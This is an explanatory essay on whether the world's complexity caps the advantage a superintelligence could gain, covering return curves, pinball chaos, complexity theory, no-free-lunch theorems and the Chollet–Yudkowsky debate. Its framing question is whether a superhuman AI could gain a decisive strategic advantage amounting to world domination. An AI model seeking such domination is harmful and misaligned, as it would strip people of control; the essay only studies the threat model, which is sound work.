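# Does environmental complexity put a ceiling on useful intelligence?

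## What the argument claims and how a ceiling is measured

How much an agent gains from extra intelligence depends partly on its environment. More intelligence would not help an attentive adult at tic-tac-toe, because they already play perfectly, but it would help a great deal at chess. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that the world at large rewards intelligence less than chess does, at least in the matters that decide who holds power. They think a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person at nearly every mental task, would reach a ceiling not very far above human performance. Others expect the ceiling to be too high to matter in practice.

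An *agent* is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Its *environment* is everything outside it, including other agents, that determines what it observes and what its actions lead to. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each possible history of observations. Intelligence here means *ability*, which is how well an agent turns a given set of information, actions and resources into results.

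A task's *return curve* plots performance on the task against ability. In the usual sketch, the curve starts low, climbs, then flattens toward a horizontal line that it never crosses. That line is the *ceiling*, the best performance any agent could reach with a given set of sensors, actions, resources and time. The flattening is *saturation*, where more ability adds little performance. *Headroom* is the ceiling minus the best present human performance. If V(π) is the average score of a policy π, the ceiling is the least upper bound of V(π) over all the policies that those sensors, actions, resources and time allow.

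AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses "headroom" in nearly this sense and adds a second question about how steep the curve is. Steepness matters for what a system slightly smarter than people could do, while headroom sets the limit for the best conceivable system.

Curves of this kind are easy to misread, partly because their shape depends on the score used. A commenter in the discussion *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*, on the web forum LessWrong, observed that a fall in a person's predictive accuracy to 99% would already make long tasks tricky. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a hundred-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. The curve between these two agents therefore looks flat if the score is accuracy per step, but steep if it is the share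 of tasks completed without a mistake.

A flat stretch may also be a plateau rather than a ceiling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), in which the task is to predict a sequence that repeats heads, tails, tails. A predictor that only counts frequencies learns that heads comes up a third of the time, so it guesses tails every time and is right on two tosses in three. More counting never improves on that. A person spots the cycle and soon gets nearly every toss right. Anyone who had tested only frequency counters would have put the ceiling at 67%, when it is 100%. But if a coin lands heads with probability 0.73, independently on every toss, an agent that sees only the past tosses can do no better than 73%, and a frequency counter matches a fully informed predictor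 after a couple of hundred tosses. The frequency counter's score levels off in both cases, so telling whether it has reached the ceiling requires knowing how the environment works.

### The argument in four steps

The case for a practical ceiling has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every environment has a best achievable performance for an agent with given sensors, actions, resources and time.
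2. In a simple enough environment, an agent of modest ability gets close to that best performance.
3. The parts of the world that matter for gaining power are simple enough in this sense.
4. Therefore an agent that plans far better than people gains no decisive strategic advantage by doing so.

The last step uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage*, which means a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what counts as one depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that was sufficient in the year 1000 might not be today.

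Premise 1 is close to a definition. If scores on a task have any upper limit, they have a least upper bound, even if no policy attains it. This does not imply anything about how high the bound is. In its reply, MIRI calls the mistake of inferring a low ceiling from the existence of one "bounded, therefore harmless", and illustrates it with a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill someone in a flame-resistant suit.

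Whether premise 2 is true by definition depends on what "simple" means. If a simple environment is one in which modest ability does nearly as well as possible, the premise is true by definition, and the argument depends entirely on premise 3. If "simple" refers to a property we can check separately, such as having short rules, premise 2 is a substantive claim. Chess counts against that claim because its rules are short, but modest ability falls well short of the best possible play.

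Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, which is empirical. Testing it means finding out how performance in business, politics, research or war changes with ability and, if performance levels off among people, whether that is a ceiling or a plateau.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption its defenders seldom state, that a small edge in performance has only small effects. This may be false, because software can run in many copies, and an edge that is slight in one contest may be large over thousands of them. A ceiling near human level would therefore weaken the case for a decisive advantage without ruling one out. A high ceiling would not establish one either, since an agent with plenty of headroom could still fail to dominate rivals who hold more resources.

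### Tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball

According to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), headroom can be small for two reasons. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. A large class of tasks falls between these extremes, in that people do them badly but a better mind could do them well. AI Impacts illustrates the three cases with games.

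The ceiling is easy to identify in tic-tac-toe. Most people learn as children how to force a draw every time, and no one can do better than that against a competent opponent. The ceiling is higher against a careless opponent, because the opponent is part of the environment. Chess is an intermediate case. The best programs have beaten the best people since 1997, which shows that human champions were well below the ceiling.

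The hard case is pinball, which *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses on an idealised table. A ball bounces without friction among three round disks set in a triangle, and the aim is to keep it there as long as possible. Two balls that start very close together hit a curved disk at slightly different angles, so their paths diverge on the way to the next disk. If R is a disk's radius and L is the gap between disks, each collision multiplies the distance between the paths by at least 2L/R, which is 5 when R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm. At that rate, an initial uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², about 244 million, over 12 collisions. It is then 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so the ball may miss the next disk entirely. Quantum mechanics rules out a usefully more precise launch, so no agent can predict the path beyond about a dozen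 bounces. Up to that limit, each fivefold improvement in precision lets an agent predict one more bounce.

The calculation is sound, but it limits how far ahead the ball can be predicted, not the score in a real game. Heninger concedes this. Professional players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that score points and return it, which keeps it out of the regions where its motion is chaotic. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* made this their main objection, and one cited professionals who can play for days without losing a ball. Others suggested dragging the ball with an electromagnet. That breaks the rules of pinball, but it shows how much a ceiling depends on which actions are permitted, and outside games the agent isn't given a list of permitted actions. Pinball belongs in the third class if the task is to predict the ball, and in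 the second if the task is to score.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes the related objection that arguments of this type tend to prove too much, because their logic applies equally to humans, who do manage to plan in a world full of chaotic systems. This objection works against the claim that chaos makes planning useless. It has less force against the weaker claim that chaos gives a better planner only a small advantage over a good one.

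The games also show why "complexity" is a misleading word in this debate. Tic-tac-toe saturates because there is so little to work out, and guessing a fair coin saturates because there is nothing to work out, so every player averages 50%. Both curves are flat at the human level, though tic-tac-toe is completely orderly and the coin is pure noise. Chollet, an AI researcher, discussed orderly environments in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that if the human environment had been static and predictable enough, evolution would have written a perfect behavioural program into the genes, as it did for many insects, and people would not have needed intelligence at all. On his account intelligence is useful because the environment changes, while on the pinball account it stops being useful when the environment is too unpredictable.

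"Complexity" covers several quantities that don't necessarily rise and fall together, so we can't simply conclude that intelligence is most useful at some middle level of complexity. An environment can be simple because its rules are short (low description complexity), it takes little computation to solve (low computational complexity), or it is easy to predict. Chess has short rules and no randomness, but is still very hard to play well. Saying the world is "too simple" or "too complex" for superhuman planning is therefore not very informative unless the kind of complexity is specified.

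### Who expects a low ceiling and who expects a high one

Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" is the best-known early version of the argument. He wrote that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence", and relied briefly on the "no free lunch" theorem, a result about averages over all possible problems. His main evidence was that most people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional control over their circumstances, which he would expect them to have if problem-solving ability were the limiting factor. The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), accepting parts of the essay but not its claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

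Five years later, Barak developed his own version with Ben Edelman in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expected AI to surpass people in engineering, hacking and much of science, and saw a ceiling only in long-range strategy, where they thought unpredictability would leave an AI chief executive with little advantage over a human one who has AI advisers. Heninger and Johnson claimed even less, arguing for low ceilings in certain domains, such as the detailed prediction of a human brain, and allowing that many other tasks leave ample room for improvement.

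Heylighen (2026) gives the most sweeping recent statement of the argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He granted that computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as theorem proving, coding and chess. Most decisions, though, concern societies, markets, ecosystems and other people, and there he expected extra reasoning to bring diminishing returns because reliable information to reason from is limited. He also cited findings that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions. Those findings measure the agents of 2026 but do not locate the ceiling, since agents can do worse than people on a task where people are themselves far below the best possible performance.

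Yudkowsky is the most persistent advocate of large headroom. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, he answers the evidence from human lives by arguing that all human brains are much the same machine in slightly different sizes, so the differences among people reveal little about minds built otherwise. He notes that the smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that no human could walk on the Moon. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. These examples refute the general rule that the best human performance marks a limit, but they are weaker evidence about any particular domain. The chimpanzee comparison shows that the physical world had a great deal of room above chimpanzees, but not how much remains above people. Go has exact rules and allows unlimited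 practice, so the result may not carry over to domains without them.

Yudkowsky later returned to the question in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, lists a practical ceiling on intelligence among the first chapter's topics. His earlier paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, addressed a related problem. It took the central issue to be the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better an AI becomes when it uses its ability to improve AI. These returns are separate from the results that greater intelligence brings in the outside world. A system might keep getting smarter long after the extra ability had stopped improving its results, or stop getting smarter while more intelligence could still have improved them a lot.

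### Known limits on any intelligence

Nobody in the dispute thinks a superintelligence could do everything. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond the human level, sets out the known constraints. The table below condenses its list.

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals cannot outrun light. Erasing information costs energy (Landauer's principle), computation has a top speed (Bremermann's limit), and a finite space with finite energy holds only so much information (the Bekenstein bound). |
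| Real time | Where no simulation is precise enough, as with weather, organisms or economies, experiments run at the world's own pace. |
| Physical manipulation | Finite space and energy rule out some arrangements of matter. The rest still take time, energy and materials to build. |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement limit both prediction and control. |
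| Complexity theory | Some problems demand impractical amounts of computation, at least in the worst case. |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem limit what any agent can compute or prove. |

These limits establish premise 1 several times over but give little support to premise 3. Genewein and colleagues state that the list does not easily yield predictions about whether a superintelligence could do certain concrete things, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. The complexity-theory row shows this gap most clearly, because a worst-case bound covers the hardest instances of a problem, and approximate methods often do well on the instances that come up in practice. The physical bounds are similarly weak evidence, because we cannot infer from a maximum speed of computation how much computation it takes to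 run a company better than its present managers do.

The same researchers think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least counting collectives of AI systems. They look for the stopping point in diminishing returns or hard limits to the growth of computing power and the algorithms that use it. Their forecast is about ability, the horizontal axis of the graph, and does not cover how much the added ability would improve performance.

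## Simple rules can make hard problems

The argument's second premise is that modest ability gets close to the best possible performance in a simple enough environment. One precise meaning of "simple" is low *description complexity*, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. Chess is simple in this sense because a short program can state its rules, and perfect play is almost as simple, though less obviously so.

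Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proved a general version of this for deterministic environments that a computer can simulate, with finitely many observations, actions and steps:

K(best policy) ≤ K(environment) + K(goal) + a constant

He counts the goal and any other agents as part of the environment, and adds a small term for the number of steps. The proof starts with the shortest program that simulates the environment and scores the results. It then adds a routine that runs every possible policy from start to finish and keeps the one with the highest score. This routine is a few lines long and the same for every environment, so its length is the constant. The combined program finds the best policy, so that policy's shortest description cannot be longer than the program.

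The inequality sets no lower limit on the complexity of the best policy. An environment could emit a long patternless string of bits and reward the agent for repeating each one. Its description would be as long as the string, but the best policy would just copy the last bit. So an environment with a long description can still be easy, and a short description guarantees only that a short program for the best policy exists.

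### What the short program costs to run

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) noted that an agent with complete knowledge of a finite environment can find the best policy by checking all its possible behaviours in advance. He remarked that this unrealistic assumption "has trivialized everything". Unlimited computing power would also make optimal chess trivial, but not driving a car, because even defining that problem is a challenge.

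Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step and the environment can respond in two ways. Over ten steps the agent may face 1,023 different histories, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. A sensible program would work backwards from the end of the game through about a million possible courses of play (4¹⁰) instead of listing every policy. But over fifty steps there are 4⁵⁰ courses of play, about 10³⁰, and a machine checking a billion billion per second would need roughly 40,000 years. The program would be barely longer, since only the number of steps has changed.

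The time or memory needed to solve a problem is called its *computational complexity*. Hernández-Orallo notes that his inequality can fail if we replace K with a measure that also counts running time, such as the one the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed.

Board games separate the two kinds of complexity well. A game is *solved* when someone has worked out the result of perfect play from the opening position and how to secure it. The table gives the number of ways to fill each board if every square or point can be in any of its possible states. These figures are upper limits on the number of positions that can arise in legal play, since they include impossible boards, such as a chessboard covered in kings.

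| Game | Squares or points | States of each | Ways to fill the board | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 3 | 19,683 | Yes, a draw |
| Checkers | 32 | 5 | 2.3 × 10²² | Yes, in 2007, a draw |
| Chess | 64 | 13 | 2.0 × 10⁷¹ | No |
| Go (19 × 19) | 361 | 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷² | No |

Go has shorter rules than chess but about 10¹⁰¹ times as many board positions. More positions don't always make a game harder, though. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps. A game with a hundred heaps of up to a thousand objects each has about 10³⁰⁰ positions, far more than Go, yet a short calculation in binary arithmetic gives a winning move whenever there is one. Nobody has found a similar shortcut that makes search unnecessary in chess or Go.

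Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined worlds that each consist only of one such game. In a tic-tac-toe world, an optimal strategy exists and programs learn it easily by playing themselves, so faster computers would speed up the games without making anyone more intelligent. A chess world also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end. No one can carry out that search in practice, so players can keep getting closer to the optimum without reaching it. Hutter thought the universe might hold enough matter to build an optimal chess player, but probably not an optimal Go player.

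Chess has a lower ceiling for an agent with a real computer than for one with unlimited computing power, while in tic-tac-toe the two ceilings are the same. When people say that a game's rules limit intelligence, they usually mean the ceiling for unlimited computing power, which may be too far beyond what real computers can reach to matter.

### The most intelligent possible agent

The same distinction applies to intelligence in general. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a score that averages an agent's performance over every environment a computer could simulate:

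Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ ranges over the environments, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, with rewards scaled so that the total stays between 0 and 1. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment with a description ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

AIXI, a mathematical agent defined by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis, with shorter ones more probable. After each observation it updates those probabilities, then chooses the action with the best expected total reward over all the remaining hypotheses. The score is a weighted average across environments, so a specialist may still beat AIXI in any particular one, as Genewein and colleagues stress.

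AIXI therefore proves that general intelligence, measured this way, has an upper bound, but not how far below it people are. Hutter wrote that he doubted people are already near the bound but could not rule it out.

AIXI itself is incomputable, meaning no program can carry out its calculations exactly. Hutter's 2003 paper also describes a computable version that does at least as well, in a sense he defines precisely, as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t units of time per step. The running time of this version is of order t · 2^l. For programs of 1,000 bits, about the length of a short sentence stored as text, 2^l is around 10³⁰¹. Genewein and colleagues add that with such brute-force approximations, linear improvements in intelligence require computing power that grows very rapidly.

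The weights in the score are also open to question. They depend only on description complexity, so an environment with short rules counts heavily whether it is as easy as tic-tac-toe or as hard as Go. They also vary somewhat with the programming language used to measure K. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may not be what matters for systems that act in our world.

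### Measuring difficulty by the policies that succeed

The length of the rules is a poor guide to difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo's proposal looks instead at the policies that do well. He began with the complexity of the simplest policy that achieves the top score, but saw that this can be misleading when a much simpler policy does nearly as well. In one of his examples, the top score requires a policy of complexity at least 30, but a policy of complexity 14 scores almost as high.

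He therefore allowed a tolerance, γ. A policy is acceptable if it scores at least

mean + (1 − γ) × (maximum − mean),

where the mean and maximum are taken over a population of policies. If γ is 0, only the top score will do. If γ is 0.25, a policy must get three quarters of the way from the average score to the best.

Difficulty can be measured with an agent that draws policies at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeps the best it has found. If the agent needs N draws for an even chance of finding an acceptable policy, the environment's difficulty is log₂ N, so a difficulty of 10 means about a thousand draws. Inverting this relation gives an *environment response curve*, which shows the expected score of an agent of ability θ, meaning one that searches about 2^θ policies. This is a return curve whose horizontal axis has a definite unit, since each extra unit of ability doubles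 the amount of search.

These curves saturate. In Hernández-Orallo's example of a normalised curve, the score levels off at an ability of about 8. This is partly by construction, because a curve cannot rise above the score of the best policy in the population. The point where it flattens is informative only if the population contains policies close to the true optimum.

His experiment shows how much that condition matters. The environments were elementary cellular automata, each a ring of 21 cells that hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 possible rules, so specifying one takes 8 bits. The agent sits on one cell and sees that cell and its neighbours. It can stay or move one cell either way, and can leave its cell alone, flip it, or set it to 0 or 1. Its reward increases with the number of 1s nearby,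 and closer cells count for more.

Hernández-Orallo generated 1,900 random policies in a language with six instructions and ran each for 300 steps under four of the rules. In the runs below, each policy started with the ring as the previous policy had left it. He then repeated the experiment with 9,500 policies, and the arrows show how the results changed.

| Rule | Best score found | Difficulty, no tolerance | Difficulty, 25% tolerance |
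|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 4.88 → 5.44 | 3.55 → 3.68 |
| 122 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 8.01 → 8.73 | 7.38 → 7.55 |
| 164 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 8.81 → 10.54 | 8.34 → 9.39 |
| 110 | 0.74 → 0.81 | 8.90 → 12.42 | 3.10 → 8.87 |

The four rules have descriptions of almost the same length, but they differ widely in difficulty. The visible complexity of their patterns doesn't predict difficulty either. Earlier studies of these automata ranked rule 164's patterns as the simplest of the four, yet good policies are much rarer for rule 164 than for rule 184.

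Rule 110 best shows how too small a search can make a plateau look like a ceiling. In the smaller sample, its curve flattened early. About nine draws were enough to get three quarters of the way to the best score of 0.74, while reaching that score took nearly 500. The larger sample included a policy that scored 0.81. Three quarters of the way to this new maximum is about 0.75, which no policy in the smaller sample had reached, and getting there took nearly 500 draws. The curve for rule 184 hardly changed with the larger sample, so its early flattening was probably real.

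This measure also assumes a blind search. As Hernández-Orallo points out, a real agent that finds a promising policy will usually modify it instead of starting over, and may rule out others without trying them. How hard a problem is for such an agent depends on whether good policies lie close to slightly worse ones, which the number of random draws doesn't measure.

### The argument that problems are too hard

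Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued that the world is too hard for extra intelligence to matter, rather than too easy, which has been the worry so far. He disputed the idea that an AI could rapidly design ever more intelligent successors, and his main example was computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still difficult, because even the fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows with the square of the problem's size. If designing intelligence is a problem of this kind, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. He presumably reasoned that doubling the effort multiplies the achievable level by √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of 2.

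The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes Naam at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and objects that the AI could simply copy itself, which would give it a successor exactly as intelligent at little cost. He then sets out a stronger and more general version of the argument. Its first three premises concern computation:

1. Most tasks an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to difficult complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems, for which no known method is fast on every large case.
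2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.

The third premise is more plausible than it may sound. If solving a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can solve problems only about ten units larger in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A computer a million times faster can solve problems about twenty units larger. If the number of steps instead grows as n², a computer a thousand times faster can solve problems about 32 times larger.

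Gwern responds to the first premise by arguing that hardness results usually concern exact solutions in the worst case. Realistic problems often contain structure that the worst cases lack. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the worst cases are intractable, but researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. He also cites a planning program that turned a satellite-scheduling task into a logical formula with nearly 20 million variables and solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

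An agent can also settle for an approximate answer. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. This is a good answer to Naam, since it shows that a planner can do well on a hard problem without solving it exactly. But it also supports the case for a ceiling, because a company that already has such a route can save at most about 0.05% of the distance, however intelligent its next planner is. Where good approximations are easy to find, the benefit of intelligence rises early and then flattens, and the problem's hardness affects only the last fraction of a percent.

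Changing the problem gets around that limit. If a warehouse robot is bad at finding its way by sight, its owners can put barcodes on the floor. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. A planner who has the best delivery route through a fixed set of cities has almost nothing left to gain, but being able to move the warehouse changes the problem and how much the planner can improve. Gwern's examples show that this happens, but not how often a more intelligent agent would find changes that people had missed.

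Gwern disputes the third premise, arguing that complexity classes leave out *constant factors*, the differences in speed that do not depend on the size of the problem. Two agents may face the same growth in difficulty, but one may run thousands of times faster because it has better code, specialised chips or more computers. This reply is strong if the time needed grows as n² but weak if it grows as 2ⁿ, as the figures above show. For exponential problems, the gains have to come mostly from avoiding exhaustive search. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about AI progress, noting that brute force fails even in chess and that the breakthroughs came from more efficient search.

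Chess and Go are also Gwern's simplest counterexample. Both are extremely hard to solve exactly, but programs play them far better than people do. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that machines could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem efficiently, as long as their imperfect rules of thumb were better than ours.

### Barriers that fell in 2026

Some of the barriers rest on unproven assumptions. Computer scientists have rarely managed to prove that a practical problem needs a lot of time. They usually assume that a few well-studied problems are hard and then show that others are at least as hard. In October 2026, several of these assumptions turned out to be false.

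The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard method takes time proportional to n², and decades of work had improved on this by only minor factors. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. They also lowered the exponent for finding shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

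The algorithm directly solves a problem about finding triangles in certain networks. Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into triangle problems, and had taken this as evidence that the triangle problems were hard. The same conversions now make 3SUM and shortest paths faster to solve, which in turn speeds up many related problems, including a standard way of comparing tree-shaped data.

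The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, the change in the exponent alone would cut the running time by less than 2%. Halving it would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. These figures overstate the gain because they ignore the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved in the same month. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true when each of its clauses involves at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(εn), where n is the number of variables and ε is some fixed positive number. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic need only 2^(O(n log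 log n / √log n)) time, so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a formula must be before the algorithm's proved bound overtakes the best earlier methods. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, this happens at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, even after Majdoddin's improvements. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates a threshold of 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

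Most of the theory built on the hypothesis also holds in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues replace the hypothesis with an older conjecture from 1990, which rules out running times of 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 2^(n^0.99). The new algorithms are consistent with that conjecture, and many earlier hardness results follow from it with a small loss in the exponent.

Software had been solving industrial logic problems with millions of variables for years before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, and the refutation did not make that software faster. A problem's complexity class is therefore poor evidence, in either direction, of how much a better planner could gain in practice.

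## What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The no-free-lunch theorems concern what an agent can infer about cases it has not yet examined, so they apply even to an agent with unlimited computing power. The barriers of complexity theory would not limit such an agent, because they depend on how long a calculation takes. Some writers have read the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that general intelligence cannot exist.

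Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the version for search. An agent faces a finite set of points, X, and each point hides a value from a finite set, Y. A function f fixes which value lies at which point. At each step the agent picks a point it has not visited and learns the value there. Its search method is the rule by which it picks, and the rule may use everything the agent has seen so far. After m looks the agent gets a score, Φ, that depends only on the values it has found, such as the highest one. Then for any two methods A and B,

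Σ_f E[Φ | f, m, A] = Σ_f E[Φ | f, m, B]

where E is the expected score. The sum runs over every possible function from X to Y and counts each one once. This is the averaging assumption, and the whole result depends on it: the two methods tie if all functions are equally likely.

Among all the functions that agree with what the agent has seen so far, equal numbers have each possible value at any point it has not visited. The agent therefore cannot predict the next value better than chance, however it chooses where to look. If the goal is to find the highest value, a method that moves towards higher neighbours does no better on average than one that moves towards lower ones.

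Wolpert (2020) stressed in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that he never meant the assumption to describe the world. He uses it to compare methods.

### Eight functions, then four

The smallest interesting case has three points, each with the value 0 or 1, which gives eight functions. The agent searches for a 1. The table compares an agent that visits the points in order with one that starts from the last point.

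| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Looks needed, first point first | Looks needed, last point first | Non-decreasing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | never | never | Yes |
| 001 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

There are eight functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of three points. Any search method that never checks the same point twice finds a 1 on its first look for four of these functions, and within two looks for six. Using the first result to choose the second point doesn't help. If the first value is 0, four functions remain, and two of them have a 1 at whichever point the method checks next.

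If the values never decrease from left to right, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 are possible. An agent that looks at the last point first succeeds immediately in three of the four cases, while one that looks at the first point first does so in only one. This ordering makes the choice of where to look first matter a great deal, but it also limits how much intelligence can help. If the last point holds a 0, there is no 1 anywhere, so after the best first look, more intelligence would not improve the result.

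How soon it saturates depends on the goal. Suppose there are 1,023 points, the values still never decrease, and the agent has to find exactly where the 1s begin. There are 1,024 possibilities. An agent that checks the points in order needs about 512 looks on average, while one that repeatedly halves the remaining range needs 10. Each look has only two outcomes, so no method can average fewer than 10. This task therefore has a ceiling too, but an agent that checks the points in order is far below it.

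*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) reports a larger version of the exercise, using all 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points and all 24 orders of visiting the points. The results on the full set were consistent with the theorem. When Sroka built new test sets from sums and differences of the same functions, the orders no longer tied, and their rankings were stable.

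All methods tie on the eight functions because shuffling any function's values among the three points produces another of the eight. Mathematicians call such a set *closed under permutation*. The four non-decreasing functions are not closed, since moving the 1 in 001 to the middle gives 010, which is not among them. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

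Closed sets are rare. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 possible sets of functions are closed, and with four points only 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint also argue that practical problems are unlikely to form closed sets. For example, delivery routes that differ by a single swap usually have similar lengths, and shuffling the lengths among the routes would destroy that pattern. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) reports that algorithms no longer tie on the real number line, except in a few extreme cases.

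But a set of functions can be closed under permutation and still have structure. For example, the functions 001, 010 and 100 each contain exactly one 1. An agent that knows this has learned something about its environment, but it still has no reason to look in one place before another. Wolpert and Macready made the general point that structure helps only if the agent's method reflects that particular structure.

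### The version for learning

In learning, the agent does not choose where to look. It receives some examples with their correct labels and has to guess the labels of the rest. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state the theorem in its simplest form. If every way of labelling the examples is equally likely, then for every learning method

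expected share of wrong guesses on unseen examples = (|Y| − 1) / |Y|

where |Y| is the number of possible labels. With two labels every method is wrong half the time, and with ten labels 90% of the time, which is what blind guessing achieves. Under this assumption a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence that the sky will be blue tomorrow.

Researchers often choose among learning methods by *cross-validation*, which means testing each method on data held back from its training and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert concludes that a researcher who kept the method that did worst would do equally well, averaged over all possible worlds. He doesn't think anyone should do this, but he argues that preferring the method that did best relies on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

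### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet's 2017 essay cited the theorem as proof that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He reasoned that if no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, intelligence makes sense only in relation to a particular problem. In his view, human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is specialised for being an octopus. He concluded that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent without regard to its situation.

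Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics. In MIRI's reply he denied that the average over all possible problems has any bearing on the world we live in, and he used coin-flipping to explain why. Someone who considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely will still give even odds on the next flip after seeing a thousand heads in a row. *Laplace's rule of succession* starts from a different assumption, that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives

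probability of heads on the next flip = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives tails a probability of 1/6 on the next toss after four heads and no tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a probability of about 2/3.

Consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, Laplace's rule predicts some sequences of coin flips worse than even odds do, but only slightly worse. We can give each predictor a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it assigned to the sequence that occurred. Over 1,000 flips, a predictor that always gives even odds has a penalty of 1,000 bits. If every flip lands heads, the penalty for Laplace's rule is about 10 bits. Its worst case is a sequence with 500 heads and 500 tails, where the penalty is about 1,005 bits. Laplace's rule does worse than even odds on about 99% of all possible sequences, but never by more than 5 bits. On the remaining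 1%, it can do better by as much as 990 bits.

Laplace's rule loses on most sequences, but it is still the better choice for anyone who expects to meet a biased coin. This also answers a stronger reading of the theorem by a commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, who argued that general intelligence is impossible because no algorithm outperforms random search on most problems.

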